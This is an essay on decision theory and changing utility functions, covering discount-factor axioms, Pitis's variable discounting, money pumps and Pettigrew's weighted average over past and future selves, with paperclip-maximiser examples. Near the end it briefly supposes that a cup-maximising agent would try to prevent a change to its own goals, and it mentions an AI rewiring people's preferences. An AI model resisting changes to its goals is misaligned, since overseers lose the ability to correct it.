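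The clip schedule also breaks the fifth axiom if the steps don't include the date. With signs of +1, -1 and +1, a history of one day with ten clips has utility 10, while an empty day followed by a day with ten clips has utility -10. Empty histories of any length have utility 0. The equation above becomes $-10=0+10\gamma(x)$, so $\gamma(x)$ would have to be -1, which the axiom doesn't allow. If each step includes the date, the axiom holds with $\gamma(x)=1$ throughout, because ten clips on Monday and ten clips on Tuesday are different steps with rewards of 10 and -10. The agent also needs preferences about impossible histories, such as two Mondays in a row, but the sum of rewards determines these.

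The axioms cover only finite histories. For endless processes, Bowling and colleagues say that an agent weakly prefers one policy to another if it weakly prefers the first policy's results over $n$ steps for every sufficiently large $n$. If the reward's sign alternates forever, this rule can leave two policies unranked, even though the agent's preferences over finite histories are complete. For example, ten permanent clips give running totals of 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on, while a single reward of 5 on the first day gives a running total that stays at 5, so neither stays ahead of the other.

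### Preferences that no fixed discount factor fits

The fifth axiom lets the discount factor vary from step to step, but most work in reinforcement learning uses a single fixed factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that a fixed factor rules out some preferences that look reasonable. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

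| Plan | Utility | Value with a fixed factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump to the low path at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, walk one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump to the middle and then to the low path | 70 | 70 |
| High path, walk one step, then make both jumps | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | -30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | -20 |

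We can find the reward for each step from the plans that end on the low path. Walking one step on the middle path before jumping is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for the extra step must be $70-0.9\times80=-2$. An agent that takes this step forever gets $-2/(1-0.9)=-20$. On the high path, the reward for a step must be $60-0.9\times70=-3$, which gives -30. So the rewards that fit five of the plans give the wrong values for the other two and put them in the wrong order.

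Other discount factors don't help. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the values of staying on the middle path and on the high path are

$$\frac{70-80\gamma}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{60-70\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

and the difference is always exactly 10 in favour of the middle path. The agent's own utilities put the high path 50 ahead.

This happens because an extra step shrinks the differences between plans by a different factor on each path, whereas a fixed discount factor would have to be the same on both. On the high path, jumping at once is 20 better than staying forever, and jumping after one step is 10 better than staying forever, so a step multiplies the difference by 0.5. On the middle path, the corresponding differences are 80 and 70, so a step multiplies the difference by 0.875.

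If the factor can vary, the utilities fit. Pitis gives one set of rewards and factors that works:

| Step | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Walk on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Walk on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from middle to low | -10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from high to middle | -2 | 0.9 |

A richer state can achieve the same result. Suppose the state records the product of all the discount factors so far, and each reward is multiplied by that product in advance. Successive steps on the high path then earn 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, which add up to 50 without further discounting. The reward for the same step now depends on what the agent did earlier. Pitis also describes a general way to build such states by grouping histories that end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what comes next. This may require infinitely many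 states, even if the environment has only a few.

If an agent is sure to follow its best plan, it may not need either repair. Pitis proves that for any fixed factor, exactly one reward function gives the correct values to the best policy and to every one-step departure from it. But that reward function can give the wrong values to worse plans. Suppose a rockfall closes the way from the middle path to the low one. With the fixed factor of 0.9, an agent on the high path values staying there at -30 and jumping to the middle path at $-2+0.9\times(-20)=-20$, so it jumps. Under the rewards and factors in the table above, staying has a utility of 50 and jumping has a utility of -2.

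Pitis derives the variable factor from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and an axiom of "dynamic consistency", which requires that if two plans begin with the same action, the agent ranks them the same way before and after that action. The utilities before and after therefore describe the same preferences, which is possible only if the utility before is a positive multiple of the utility after, plus a constant. The constant is the reward for the action and the multiple is the discount factor.

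The factor can occasionally exceed 1. Suppose we raise the factor for the high path to 1.2, and the agent trips and slides to the middle path half the time it tries to stay on the high one. The utility $U$ of trying to stay, and jumping to the low path after a fall, satisfies $U=25+1.2(0.5U+0.5\times80)$, so it is 182.5. Rewards along an endless walk on the high path would grow without limit, but the agent is certain to fall eventually. But the factor can't be negative. An agent whose utilities tomorrow are -1 times its utilities today violates dynamic consistency, whatever the factors and rewards.

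### Weights that agree from one day to the next

Dynamic consistency is easiest to check when the agent's utility is a weighted sum. We can then use Lattimore and Hutter's condition on $d_t^k$, the weight at time $k$ on a reward at time $t$. Extended to negative weights, it requires a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each $k$ such that

$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\qquad\text{for every }t\geq k$$

Weights on past dates don't matter, because the agent can no longer affect those rewards.

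The weights must keep their proportions, because any change in the ratio between two weights reverses the agent's preference for some pair of rewards. Suppose that on Monday the agent gives Tuesday a weight of 1 and Wednesday a weight of 0.5, and that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 1.1 units that day and 2 units on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers the 1.1 units, since 2 units on Wednesday are worth only 1. If by Tuesday the weight on Wednesday has risen to 0.6 while Tuesday's is still 1, the later reward is worth 1.2 and the agent prefers to wait.

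For a dated schedule, we can show directly that signs make no difference. Let $w_t$ be the weight the schedule gives to day $t$, and let $n_t$ and $m_t$ be the numbers of clips under two plans that are identical before day $k$. Write $V_k$ for the value of the days from $k$ onwards. Then

$$V_1(n)-V_1(m)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t(n_t-m_t)=\sum_{t=k}^{T}w_t(n_t-m_t)=V_k(n)-V_k(m)$$

The days before $k$ add nothing to the difference between the plans, because $n_t=m_t$ on those days. The difference is therefore the same on day $k$ as on day 1, whatever the signs of the weights. If outcomes are uncertain, the same argument works with expected numbers of clips.

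Suppose instead that on day $k$ the agent multiplies its entire utility function by -1. The weights keep their proportions, but $\alpha_k$ is now negative. The difference between the plans becomes $-\left(V_1(n)-V_1(m)\right)$, so every strict preference about the remaining days reverses and only ties stay the same. A known series of plus and minus signs is therefore harmless if each sign applies only to the reward on its own date, but it causes these reversals if each change of sign applies to the agent's whole utility function.

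Signs that depend on the distance from the present also cause reversals. If the weights "slide", meaning that $d_t^k$ depends only on the delay $t-k$, the weight Tuesday's agent puts on a date is the weight Monday's agent puts on the day before. The condition then becomes $d_{t-1}^1=\alpha_2 d_t^1$. Each weight is the previous one multiplied by $1/\alpha_2$, which is ordinary discounting at a constant positive rate. The economist Robert Strotz reached this result in the 1950s for weights without negative values. For an agent to have alternating signs and keep its plans the same, the signs must depend on the date itself.

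Small departures from the condition cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that always follows the plan that currently looks best. Judged by its starting weights, its loss is at most roughly the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights, plus the difference between its first and last weights. With rewards between 0 and 1, rounding errors that add up to 0.01 can therefore cause a loss of only a few hundredths. Their theorem covers weights from 0 to 1, so it doesn't apply to a change of sign. Such a change isn't a small departure anyway, because moving a weight from 1 to -1 is a total change of 2, even if it happens in a thousand small steps.

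### Two rewards with different discount factors

An agent can also reverse its preferences when it has two goals that are each consistent and recalculates their sum each day. Suppose that having a clip on a given day counts as +10 for amusement and −6 for mess. The agent multiplies amusement by 0.5 for each day of delay and mess by 0.9.

| When the agent has the clip | Amusement | Mess | Net value now |
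|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | -6 | 4 |
| Tomorrow | 5 | -5.4 | -0.4 |
| In two days | 2.5 | -4.86 | -2.36 |

On Monday, the agent wants a clip that day but none on Tuesday or Wednesday. On Tuesday, it wants one that day after all. The net value of a Tuesday clip has changed sign, although neither reward has changed. An agent with only one of the two rewards would never change its mind.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which such an agent does badly. Each day the agent can either work, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, or play, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5.

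| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It therefore plays forever, even though every day it considers that the worst of these four plans.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights for the two goals avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes that each goal satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, that the combined preferences do too, and that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever both goals are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the values for each goal, plus a constant. Compare two plans that start with the same action,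 and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between them tomorrow according to each goal. The combined difference is

$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1+w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2\ \text{ today,}\qquad w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2\ \text{ tomorrow}$$

These have the same sign for all plans only if the first is a positive multiple of the second, which requires $\gamma_1=\gamma_2$ unless one of the weights is 0.

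The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight on each goal by that goal's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth $0.9\times3=2.7$, while playing once more is worth $0.5\times0.5+0.9\times0.9\times3=2.68$, so the agent keeps to its plan. The combined reward is now non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on more than the original state and action. Pitis shows that the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal. If the discount factors are constant, the date alone is enough, because the weights follow a fixed schedule.

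The drawback of this consistency is that after ten days, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to $(5/9)^{10}$, or about 0.003, even if the agent enjoys playing as much as ever. The agent still follows the plan that looked best on the first day. Whether the plan should also depend on what looks best on later days is a separate question.

The same arithmetic applies to groups. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that a society whose members each discount at a constant rate may have a collective rate that isn't constant. For two people with daily discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the average weights on today and the next three days are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The first day of delay removes 30% of the value, and the third removes about 19% of what remains. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*,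 point out that a group can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance, so that its weights depend on the date as well as the delay. They argue that we can't tell from people's observed choices which of the two properties a group should keep, but that keeping time invariance often has unattractive results.

### Whether a changing utility function violates the axioms

Some people argue that a function that changes over time breaks the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so it shouldn't be called a utility function.

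On Monday, the agent wants clips on all three days and ranks all lotteries by the expected number of clips. On Tuesday, it wants no clips on any day and ranks lotteries by minus the expected number. Each ranking satisfies every axiom. We find a violation only if we put both days' preferences into one list. In that list, ten clips are strictly better than none and none are strictly better than ten, but a strict preference can run in only one direction. The axioms don't require us to make such a list. Similarly, someone who thinks on Monday that rain is likely and on Tuesday that it is unlikely doesn't violate the laws of probability, which constrain a person's beliefs at one time. We need a further rule for how beliefs should change. Dynamic consistency is such a rule for preferences, and the agent violates it without violating any of the four axioms.

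Independence alone does not imply consistency over time, although Bowling and colleagues show that it implies something close. If an agent prefers one continuation of a history to another, it must have the same preference when that history is only a possibility. The agent with the limit on Tuesday's clips violated this principle. However, the principle constrains only one set of preferences. To apply it to an agent on two different days, we have to assume that Tuesday's preferences are Monday's preferences with Monday's events filled in, and that assumption is false when the utility function changes.

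An unchanging function can also account for some people who seem to change, because they are really discovering what they wanted all along and their preferences change with new information. But suppose the clip agent knows on Monday exactly how it will rank every lottery on Tuesday, and still wants there to be clips on Tuesday. Its change of mind on Tuesday can't be a discovery, because it already knew everything about its new preferences.

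We can also define a single utility function for the agent's whole existence. Unless we fit that function to the agent's behaviour afterwards, we must first decide how to combine Monday's ranking with Tuesday's, and the axioms don't determine how to do that.

### Money pumps

A more practical objection is that preferences that change cost the agent money. In a "money pump", an agent willingly makes a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus the fees. Suppose here that the reward counts only the clips the agent owns. The agent has ten on Monday, pays 1 unit on Tuesday to give them away, and pays 1 unit on Wednesday to get them back. It seems to have spent 2 units and gained nothing.

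| How clips count on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | Keep the clips | Give them away and recover them |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, +1 | 20 | 18 |
| +1, -1, +1 | 10 | 18 |
| +1, +1, +1 | 30 | 18 |
| -1, -1, -1 | -30 | -22 |

The trades are a pure loss of 2 only if owning the clips on Tuesday earned nothing, as in the first row. For the agent with the dated schedule, in the second row, the trades lose 2 but avoid a loss of 10. A shop owner who pays to move stock on the day of a stock tax makes the same kind of trade. The money-pump argument compares only what the agent has at the beginning and the end, so it leaves out part of the reward if what the agent has in between also counts.

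The last two rows show the functions of the agent that changes. The trades lose 12 units by its Monday and Wednesday function but gain 8 by its Tuesday function, so this isn't a clear case of self-defeat either.

In a clearer case, the agent receives nothing between the trades. On Monday, the changing agent pays 1 unit for a contract for ten clips that will exist only on Wednesday, since it values the clips at 10. On Tuesday it values them at -10, so it pays another unit to cancel. It never had any clips, and it is 2 units poorer than if it had done nothing, which is worse under all its functions. The agent with the dated schedule wouldn't cancel, because on Tuesday it still wants clips on Wednesday.

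Even this loss is more limited than the one facing an agent with circular preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at once, a trader can charge it for swapping each for the one it prefers, and repeat the cycle as often as they like. The changing agent can lose in this way only when its function changes and it either didn't foresee the change or ignored it. If it knows on Monday that it will cancel the contract, it has no reason to buy it, though it may well pay for one that it can't cancel.

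## Which utility function should judge: the present one, the later one or a mixture

Whether the changing agent should pay for a contract it can't cancel depends on which of its utility functions we use to judge the result. A version of this question with a longer delay appeared in an exchange on LessWrong. A paperclip maximiser knows that in one year it will become a paperclip minimiser. Today it must decide whether to accept a two-year project that nobody can stop once it has begun.

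Suppose the project delivers 100 clips at the end, and refusing it leads to none. The agent's present utility function assigns +1 to each clip, so the project is worth 100 under that function. The later function assigns -1 to each clip, so the project is worth -100. Refusing is worth 0 under both functions.

Under a dated schedule, with clips counting as +1 in the first year and -1 after that, the agent would refuse, because the clips arrive in the second year. The changing agent has a harder choice, because today it wants clips to exist in two years. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't help choose between the utility functions, since each function satisfies them.

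### The case for the present function

One side of the exchange argued that the agent will accept, because its present function is the only standard it has today for ranking outcomes. The agent may understand that a minimiser would rank them the other way, but that fact can't affect its choice unless its present function gives the fact some weight.

A commenter on *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* makes the same point about people. If you learned that somebody would rewire your brain tonight to make you want to commit mass murder, you would warn people, not buy knives today to help your future self. Another commenter observes that a clip maximiser wants clips, not "whatever my utility function favours", since a utility function that referred only to itself would be empty.

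On this view, later desires count only if the agent cares about them now. Suppose an agent values each clip at 1 and gives weight $c$ to its later self's score. Accepting is then worth $100-100c$, so the agent refuses if $c$ is greater than 1. A pure clip maximiser has $c = 0$, so it accepts.

This argument is hard to fault as a prediction about an agent that always maximises its present function. It is less convincing as an account of what an agent ought to do, because it assumes that an agent should decide by what it values now. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, distinguishes "local" utilities, which record what someone values at one time, from "decision-making" utilities, which they should choose by and which may also draw on what they valued before or will value later. Pettigrew objects that if the current self always decides alone, a person can never give up their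 present values unless doing so serves those values.

Pettigrew also considers using the utility function the agent would most like to have. This helps someone who watches reality television and wishes they preferred Handel. But preferences about preferences can change too. The maximiser would presumably like to remain a maximiser, and a year later it may be just as glad to be a minimiser, so its present and later preferences about which utility function to have may also conflict.

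### The case for the function in force when the clips arrive

The other side of the exchange held that an agent should judge each outcome by the utility function it will have when that outcome occurs. The agent wants the 100 clips now, but it will want them gone by the time they arrive.

This rule gives the right answer in many everyday cases. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday. You prefer lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate at the end, so you should ask for chocolate. However, your values arguably never change here. On both days you want to enjoy the ice cream, and only the flavour you enjoy changes. The clip agent has no such constant aim behind its two functions, because it never wanted to enjoy the clips or "to get what I want at the time".

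The rule also has trouble with long projects. Pettigrew imagines a writer who badly wants to have written a novel, but will stop caring once she finishes it. If we judge each moment only by what she values at that moment, she never gets anything she wants, so she shouldn't start. Pettigrew thinks writing the book would be perfectly rational.

A more serious objection is that the rule rewards acquiring desires that are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between two careers. She values the life of a conservation officer at 6 and that of a police officer at 2, but if she joins the police, the job will gradually change her until she values that life at 18. Judged by the later function, she should join the police, however much of her present outlook she would lose. Similarly, the clip agent could acquire a liking for dust so strong that it valued the world exactly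 as it is at 1,000. That would score higher than any project to make or destroy clips, although by either of its clip functions, the world would be no better. *Delayed Gratification* raises a similar concern about an AI that rewires everyone to love a universe full of tiny smiley faces and then makes one.

This objection is stronger against the rule in general than against refusing the project. The clip agent can't choose its later function, so it can't do better by lowering its standards. Relying on later judgments also requires trusting them, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls questionable if we worry about undue influence on the later self.

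### Judging each life by the person who leads it

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) deals with choices that determine the chooser's later preferences. For example, you might prefer being single if you marry, and prefer being married if you stay single. Bykvist proposes judging each life by the attitude you would have towards it while living it, and ignoring what you would think of it if you lived the other one.

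Here is an example with numbers:

| | Value of being married | Value of being single |
|---|---|---|
| Your function if you marry | 4 | 6 |
| Your function if you stay single | 5 | -3 |

In each row, you prefer the life you don't have. Under Bykvist's principle, we compare the 4 in the first row with the -3 in the second, so you should marry. Bykvist warns elsewhere that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us while desires determine what is good for us. The table shows how this could happen. By the desires you would have in each life, being married is good for you and being single is bad for you. But by the preferences you would have if you were married, being single is better, so a bad life would be better for you than a good one.

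The principle doesn't settle the two-year decision, because the agent turns into a minimiser whatever it does. If it accepts, it spends the first year pleased that the clips are coming and the second year displeased. If it refuses, both years score 0. We still need a way to combine the two attitudes within the life that includes the project. Bykvist is also writing about prudence, or how well a life goes for the person who leads it, but a clip maximiser doesn't care how well its own life goes.

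### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group whose members are their past, present and possible future selves. The present self makes the choice on behalf of the whole group. Under this "Aggregate Utility Solution", the agent should choose the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P_a(s)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a,w_s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state, which specifies the outside world, $w_s$, and the agent's utility function at each time. $P_a(s)$ is the probability that the agent now assigns to $s$ if it performs $a$. $U_{s,i}$ is the agent's utility function at time $i$ in state $s$, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight on that function. The weights are never negative, and in each state they add up to 1.

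In the two-year decision, the agent is certain what will happen, so there is only one state for each act. If we give the present function a weight of 0.7, the later one 0.3 and any past ones 0, accepting is worth

$$0.7\times100+0.3\times(-100)=40$$

Refusing is worth 0, so the agent accepts. It would be indifferent if the weights were equal, and it would refuse if the later function had the larger weight.

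The agent needs to average only its utilities, not its beliefs, because its present beliefs should already take account of its past evidence and of anything it can predict about its future evidence. Similarly, when one member of a group decides for everyone, the others have a complaint if that member uses only their own values, but not if that member uses their own best estimate of the facts.

Pettigrew also considers combining the selves' rankings of the options, which would avoid putting numbers on their values. But rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. We would know only that one of the clip agent's selves ranks accepting first and the other ranks refusing first.

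The argument for using a weighted average is that a compromise should differ as little as possible from what each self thinks. The present self's utilities for accepting and refusing are the pair (100, 0), and the later self's are (-100, 0). The compromise (40, 30) is a straight-line distance of about 67 from the present self's pair and about 143 from the later self's. The weighted average (40, 0) is closer to both, at 60 and 140. Pettigrew uses a theorem that generalises this example: some alternative is closer to every self if a compromise isn't a weighted average of their utilities, but not if it is.

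Anyone who rejects straight-line distance as the measure of disagreement can resist this argument, although Pettigrew derives that measure from five simpler conditions. The argument also doesn't rule out using only the present function or only the later one, because a weighted average can give one function a weight of 1 and the other 0. To reject using only the present function, we have to rely on the earlier objection that the current self shouldn't always decide alone.

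### An earlier formula with three kinds of value

Pettigrew had earlier proposed a different formula in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*. It divides the value of an outcome into three parts and treats changes in each part differently:

- Objective value is what the agent takes to be right or wrong for everyone, such as a just immigration policy. Only its present opinion counts.
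- Momentary value belongs to experiences that matter only while they last, such as a day at a water park. What counts is how the agent values the experience when it happens.
- Enduring value belongs to things the agent cares about even when they aren't happening, such as a lifelong friendship. The opinions of its present and future selves all count, and we add them up.

How we should judge the two-year decision depends on which kind of value clips have. If their value is objective, the project scores 100. If it is momentary, the project scores -100 on the day the clips arrive. If it is enduring, and we count one self for each year, 100 and -100 cancel out, and each further year as a minimiser subtracts another 100.

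This explains why people's intuitions differ from case to case, but someone still has to classify the value. A maximiser whose goal is simply that clips exist seems to give them enduring value, since the goal applies even before they exist. The goal doesn't include any claim about whether everyone else ought to want them.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds few rules that every rational agent must follow in choosing weights, but he offers reasons for giving one self more weight than another. Most of them come from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that how closely two selves are connected through shared memories, beliefs and aims often matters more in ethics than whether they are the same person.

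The weight given to past selves is the most disputed. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this wish wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. The question is whether it gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost it. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that past selves sometimes make sacrifices that benefit the present self. Someone who gave up evenings with friends to study, hoping to become a musician, may now have a place to study physics at university because of it. It is reasonable for them to give some weight to their earlier wish to be a musician, and Pettigrew thinks they may even be obliged to.

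The maximiser wants there to be clips in two years whether or not it will still want them then, so its wish has the same form as the one in Parfit's poet example. If abandoned wishes count for nothing, nothing will count in favour of the clips on the day they arrive. Anyone who thinks the agent should accept has to explain why a wish can justify starting the clip project today but would count for nothing at the end.

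Parfit thought it reasonable to care less about future selves who share fewer of our memories and beliefs, and these are usually the more distant ones. He also thought that a change of values weakens our connection to a future self. In his best-known example, a young Russian socialist signs a document that will give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to do so if he ever loses his ideals and asks her to. Years later he asks. Parfit thought she should keep her promise, because in an important sense the man who asks isn't the man she made it to.

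Pettigrew therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to the present self's, counting only values relevant to the decision. For Aneri, joining the police beats conservation work only if $2(1-w)+18w>6$, where $w$ is the weight on her future self as a police officer. This means $w$ must be above ¼, which is less likely the more the job would change her values.

The closest match to the clip agent is Fernando, who can sign up now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children instead, and he can't back out later. Like the clip agent, he can't control his later values, but he can control what happens to the money. If the weight on the retired Fernando depended only on how far away retirement is, the retired Fernando could outweigh the present one just by wanting the money badly enough. This needn't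 happen if the weight falls as his later values move further from his present ones. For example, if the later clip function scored the project at -300 but its weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the total would be $90-30=60$. The weight has to fall quickly enough, since any weight above 0.25 would make the total negative.

When the sign changes, which is the case where we most wanted a compromise, this suggestion gives almost the same result as using the present function alone. A function that reverses every preference is about as far from the present one as a function of the same strength can be, so it gets a low weight in the mixture.

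The mixture can also reverse its own verdict. Suppose the agent always gives 0.7 to its current function and 0.3 to the other. Today it scores the project at 40. After the change, it scores the same project at

$$0.3\times100+0.7\times(-100)=-40$$

so it regrets having accepted. If it attached the weights permanently to particular dates, its verdict wouldn't change, but then it would need a reason for favouring one date over another. Pettigrew considers equal weights the only principled choice of this kind, and rejects a requirement to use them because people might feel alienated from the resulting decisions. Equal weights also aren't possible for an agent that exists forever, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1. Pitis points out that with endless periods and bounded utilities, some finite group of early selves in effect decides everything.

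Pettigrew accepts that agents with shifting weights can lose money through a series of trades, but denies that this makes them irrational. If someone prefers one theatre ticket in the morning and another in the afternoon, we can't show that they chose badly overall, because there is no single set of preferences to judge them by. This reply is less persuasive for the cancelled contract in the previous section, because an agent that hadn't foreseen that its function would change ended up worse off by all its functions.

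### Putting the two functions on one scale

The score of 40 assumes that a clip will be exactly as bad for the minimiser as it is good for the maximiser. If we multiply the later function by 3, so that each clip counts as -3, the total becomes

$$0.7\times100+0.3\times(-300)=-20$$

and the agent should refuse. Yet expected utility theory treats the two versions of the later function as the same, because they rank all gambles in the same way. Taken alone, neither function tells us how its units compare with the other's. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising this problem for the different selves of one person. It also affects Bykvist's comparison between 4 and -3, since those numbers come from different functions.

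The later self's choices may not help either. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that people's choices reveal only part of what they prefer, because nobody can affect their own past. Once the project is under way, the minimiser can't stop it, so its choices never show how much it would give up to do so. Offering it other gambles involving clips would only reveal how it compares different numbers of clips.

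In the two-year decision, we need to match only the units, because adding a constant to the later function changes its scores for accepting and refusing by the same amount and so preserves their order. When the choice affects which utility function the agent will have, we also have to match the zero points. For example, if the agent becomes a minimiser only if it accepts, subtracting 200 from the minimiser's function lowers the score for accepting from 40 to $70-90=-20$ but leaves refusing at 0, which reverses their order.

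The zero-one rule gives every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. If both clip functions cover outcomes from 0 to 100 clips, accepting scores 0.7 and refusing 0.3. If the minimiser's function also covers 1,000 clips, then 100 clips have a utility of 0.9 for it instead of 0, and accepting scores $0.7+0.3\times0.9=0.97$. The minimiser's objection to accepting becomes much weaker only because its range now includes a worse outcome. Pettigrew rejects the rule for this reason.

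Pettigrew's own answer is to compare changes in value over time with differences in value at one time. Let $U_0$ be the present function and $U_1$ the later one. Suppose the agent can judge that the fall in the value of outcome $o_2$ equals the present difference between $o_1$ and $o_2$:

$$U_0(o_1)-U_0(o_2)=U_0(o_2)-U_1(o_2)$$

Once we choose a scale for $U_0$, this gives us $U_1(o_2)$. A second such judgment, about an outcome to which the later self assigns a different utility, fixes the zero and the unit of the later scale.

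For the clip agent, suppose that having no clips is equally good before and after the change, so $U_1(0)=0$. If the value of 100 clips falls by the present difference in value between 300 clips and 100, which is 200, then $U_1(100)=100-200=-100$ and the project scores 40. If it falls by the present difference between 500 clips and 100, which is 400, then $U_1(100)=100-400=-300$ and the project scores -20. Tripling the scale of $U_1$ now reflects a different judgment about how much the agent's values have changed.

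Pettigrew can say this because he thinks strength of desire is a real psychological quantity that shows in hope, disappointment and willingness to take risks. People can plausibly make rough comparisons between the strength of their past and present desires. It is far less clear what would make such a comparison true for an agent that consists only of a rule for ranking gambles. Its designer may have to decide how many units of the first function equal one unit of the second, and that decision can determine whether the project goes ahead.

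A published criticism concerns the gambles we use to measure each utility function. The standard method measures how large a risk somebody would take to get one sure outcome instead of another. But the risk of regret, or of becoming someone they now find morally objectionable, may itself matter to a person facing a major change, and a method based on sure outcomes would leave this out. The objection is weak for a maximiser that cares only about the number of clips, but stronger for someone like Aneri.

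### Later utilities that the agent can't know

So far the clip agent has known exactly what its later function will be. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often can't know this. Becoming a parent, for example, is unlike anything they have been through before, so they can't tell in advance what it will be like or how much they will value it. If a rational choice requires consulting their own utilities, they seem unable to make one.

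Paul suggests deciding instead on the basis of how much we value discovering what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out everything else we care about. He proposes treating our own future utilities as one more thing to be uncertain about. In a simplified example, a survey of parents finds that 30% value being a parent at -12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Somebody with no better information could use these figures as probabilities, which gives an expected value of

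$$0.3\times(-12)+0.6\times3+0.1\times10=-0.8$$

and compare this with the value of remaining childless.

Similarly, suppose the clip agent knows that it will become a minimiser but not how strongly it will feel. Each clip will count as -3 with probability $p$ and as -1 otherwise. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the project is worth

$$70-0.3\,(100+200p)=40-60p$$

so the agent should accept if $p$ is less than ⅔. It can't wait for better information, because it must decide today.

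Paul replies that people who choose a life based on statistics about others are alienated from their own decision. Pettigrew answers that such people use the statistics as evidence about what they themselves will value, rather than letting the majority choose for them. The philosopher Sarah Moss also objects that probabilities based on such statistics don't amount to knowledge, which rational decisions require. Pettigrew thinks justified probabilities are enough, but agrees that sparse statistics may not justify them.

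Paul's argument also makes it harder to put the two functions on one scale. To equate the future fall in the value of 100 clips with some present difference, the agent has to know today how strongly it will feel after the change. An agent that can read its later function in its own code knows which outcomes it will prefer, but it may not be able to work out from the code how a unit of that function compares with a unit of the present one.

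## What an agent should do before its goal changes

An agent that has chosen which utility function to judge by still has to work out how to act before the change, because its later self will make some of the decisions. The LessWrong discussion that led to the "grue" cups comparison began with a puzzle about this. In it, an agent wants to make cups but knows that from New Year it will want to make paperclips instead. Its only decision is when to start a paperclip factory.

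The puzzle's author argued that an intelligent agent would start at once, because intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and paperclips will be the desired outcome from January on. A commenter replied that nobody desires them yet in December. The puzzle has no answer as it stands, because it doesn't specify what the agent would lose by starting early or which reward function should be used to evaluate the result.

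Suppose the factory takes ten days to build and then makes 5 clips a day, and that nothing after January counts. The factory makes 155 clips in January if the agent starts building on 22 December, but only 105 if it starts on 1 January. Let $c$ be the number of cups the agent loses by starting early, and suppose a cup and a clip are worth the same.

| What judges the result | Gain from starting early | When the agent starts early |
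|---|---|---|
| Present function, which counts only cups | $-c$ | Only if it gains cups by doing so |
| Dated schedule: cups in December, clips in January | $50-c$ | If $c$ is below 50 |
| Pettigrew's weighted average, with 0.7 on cups and 0.3 on clips | $15-0.7c$ | If $c$ is below about 21 |
| Later function, which counts only clips | 50 | Always |

In the original puzzle the agent has nothing else to do, so $c$ seems to be 0. Both starting dates then score equally under the present function, so either is optimal. If starting early loses the agent even a hundredth of a cup, it should wait.

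A cup maximiser with more options would try to prevent the change, because its current reward function also counts cups made in January. If it couldn't, it would use up anything that could help make clips later, even for one more cup now. An agent that does care about its later function also has to know what that function will be. If it is equally likely to become a maximiser or a minimiser of clips, the factory has an expected value of 0, so it isn't worth giving up even one cup for it.

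### Naive, sophisticated and committed planning

The cup agent needs nothing from its later self, but many plans depend on what the later self does. An agent can deal with this in three ways:

- A naive planner follows whichever plan looks best at the time, and assumes that it will carry out the rest.
- A sophisticated planner predicts what its later selves will do, and chooses the best plan among those they will really carry out.
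- A committed planner restricts its later choices, so that its later selves have to carry out the plan it prefers now.

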